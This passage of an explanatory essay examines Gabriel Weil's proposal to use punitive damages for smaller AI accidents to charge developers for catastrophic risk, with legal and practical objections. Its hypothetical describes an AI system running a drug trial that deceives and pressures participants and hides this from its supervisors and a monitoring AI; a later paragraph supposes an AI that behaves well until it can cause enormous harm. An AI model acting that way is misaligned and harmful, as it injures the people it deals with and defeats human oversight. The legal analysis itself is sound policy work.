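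### Punitive damages for near misses

None of these remedies can make a company pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* charging developers for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents.

Ordinary damages make a developer bear the cost of its risks only if it can pay. A developer could not pay after a catastrophe, and there might be no working courts to order payment. But a dangerous system may first cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. A court could then award damages that also cover the larger risk, while the company still has money.

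Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing an average of $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages.

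Weil would allow these damages even if the company was only negligent, or strictly liable without negligence. The company couldn't avoid them by staying ignorant, so it would have more reason to test. Suppose the hazard that the $5 million test looks for also carried a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the hazard existed and caused its usual $500 million of harm, a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages. The average cost of not testing would rise from $100 million to $300 million.

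The clinical-trial example leaves out how likely the smaller accident was. If its chance was only one in four, the developer would have expected to pay $500 million in punitive damages for a risk that cost other people $2 billion. To raise that expected payment to $2 billion, the court would have to award $8 billion.

### Objections to the proposal

Under current law, courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely prove either in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, but plaintiffs would still have to connect the accident to the catastrophe. The developer in the clinical-trial example could argue that a system that lied to fill a drug trial had not shown that it could or would do anything worse.

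The constitutional limit on punitive damages would be harder to change, because a legislature cannot remove it by statute. The proposal requires a punitive award of $2 billion, which is 200 times the compensation. Courts usually limit punitive damages to a single-digit multiple of compensation, so the participants would receive at most $90 million, less than 5 percent of that amount. Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But under *Philip Morris v. Williams*, juries cannot punish a company for harm to people outside the case, who would have suffered almost all of the $1 trillion loss.

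The damages would also be hard to estimate. Punitive damages would be $200 million if the chance of catastrophe were 0.02 percent and $20 billion if it were 2 percent, and each side could probably find an expert to support its preferred figure. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. That is a fair point, but a regulator can require more testing based on a rough ranking of dangers, whereas a jury has to choose an amount of money.

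Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mainly fill gaps until AI regulation is in place. According to Weil, they worry that legal doctrine will develop too slowly, that some developers will ignore the threat of liability, and that strict liability could slow innovation. In response, Weil suggests legislation that sets the rules in advance and requires more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Strict liability would also reward developers for inventing new safety measures, while negligence requires only established ones. Harvard College (2026) lists a February talk in which Weil was to present the same combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages.

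Kierans and colleagues favor a limit on liability, like the one for nuclear power, for developers that obtain a safety certificate. Trout favors one backed by compulsory insurance. Weil opposes such a limit. He argues that it makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if the purpose is to make developers more careful. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

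The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. In a post for LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with catastrophic risks when smaller accidents are unlikely to precede them. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give courts no earlier harm to act on. Courts also cannot easily hold a developer liable when its progress pushes competitors to take more risks.

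Developers might even learn to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger. For example, the company running the clinical trial could block its system from contacting patients but leave its tendency to deceive people unchanged. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that this could be a problem and said the formula for damages should give heavy weight to how closely the smaller harm is linked to the catastrophic risk. Damages would be highest for accidents that a developer could prevent only by making its systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. A jury would have to estimate the strength of that link as well as the size of the risk.
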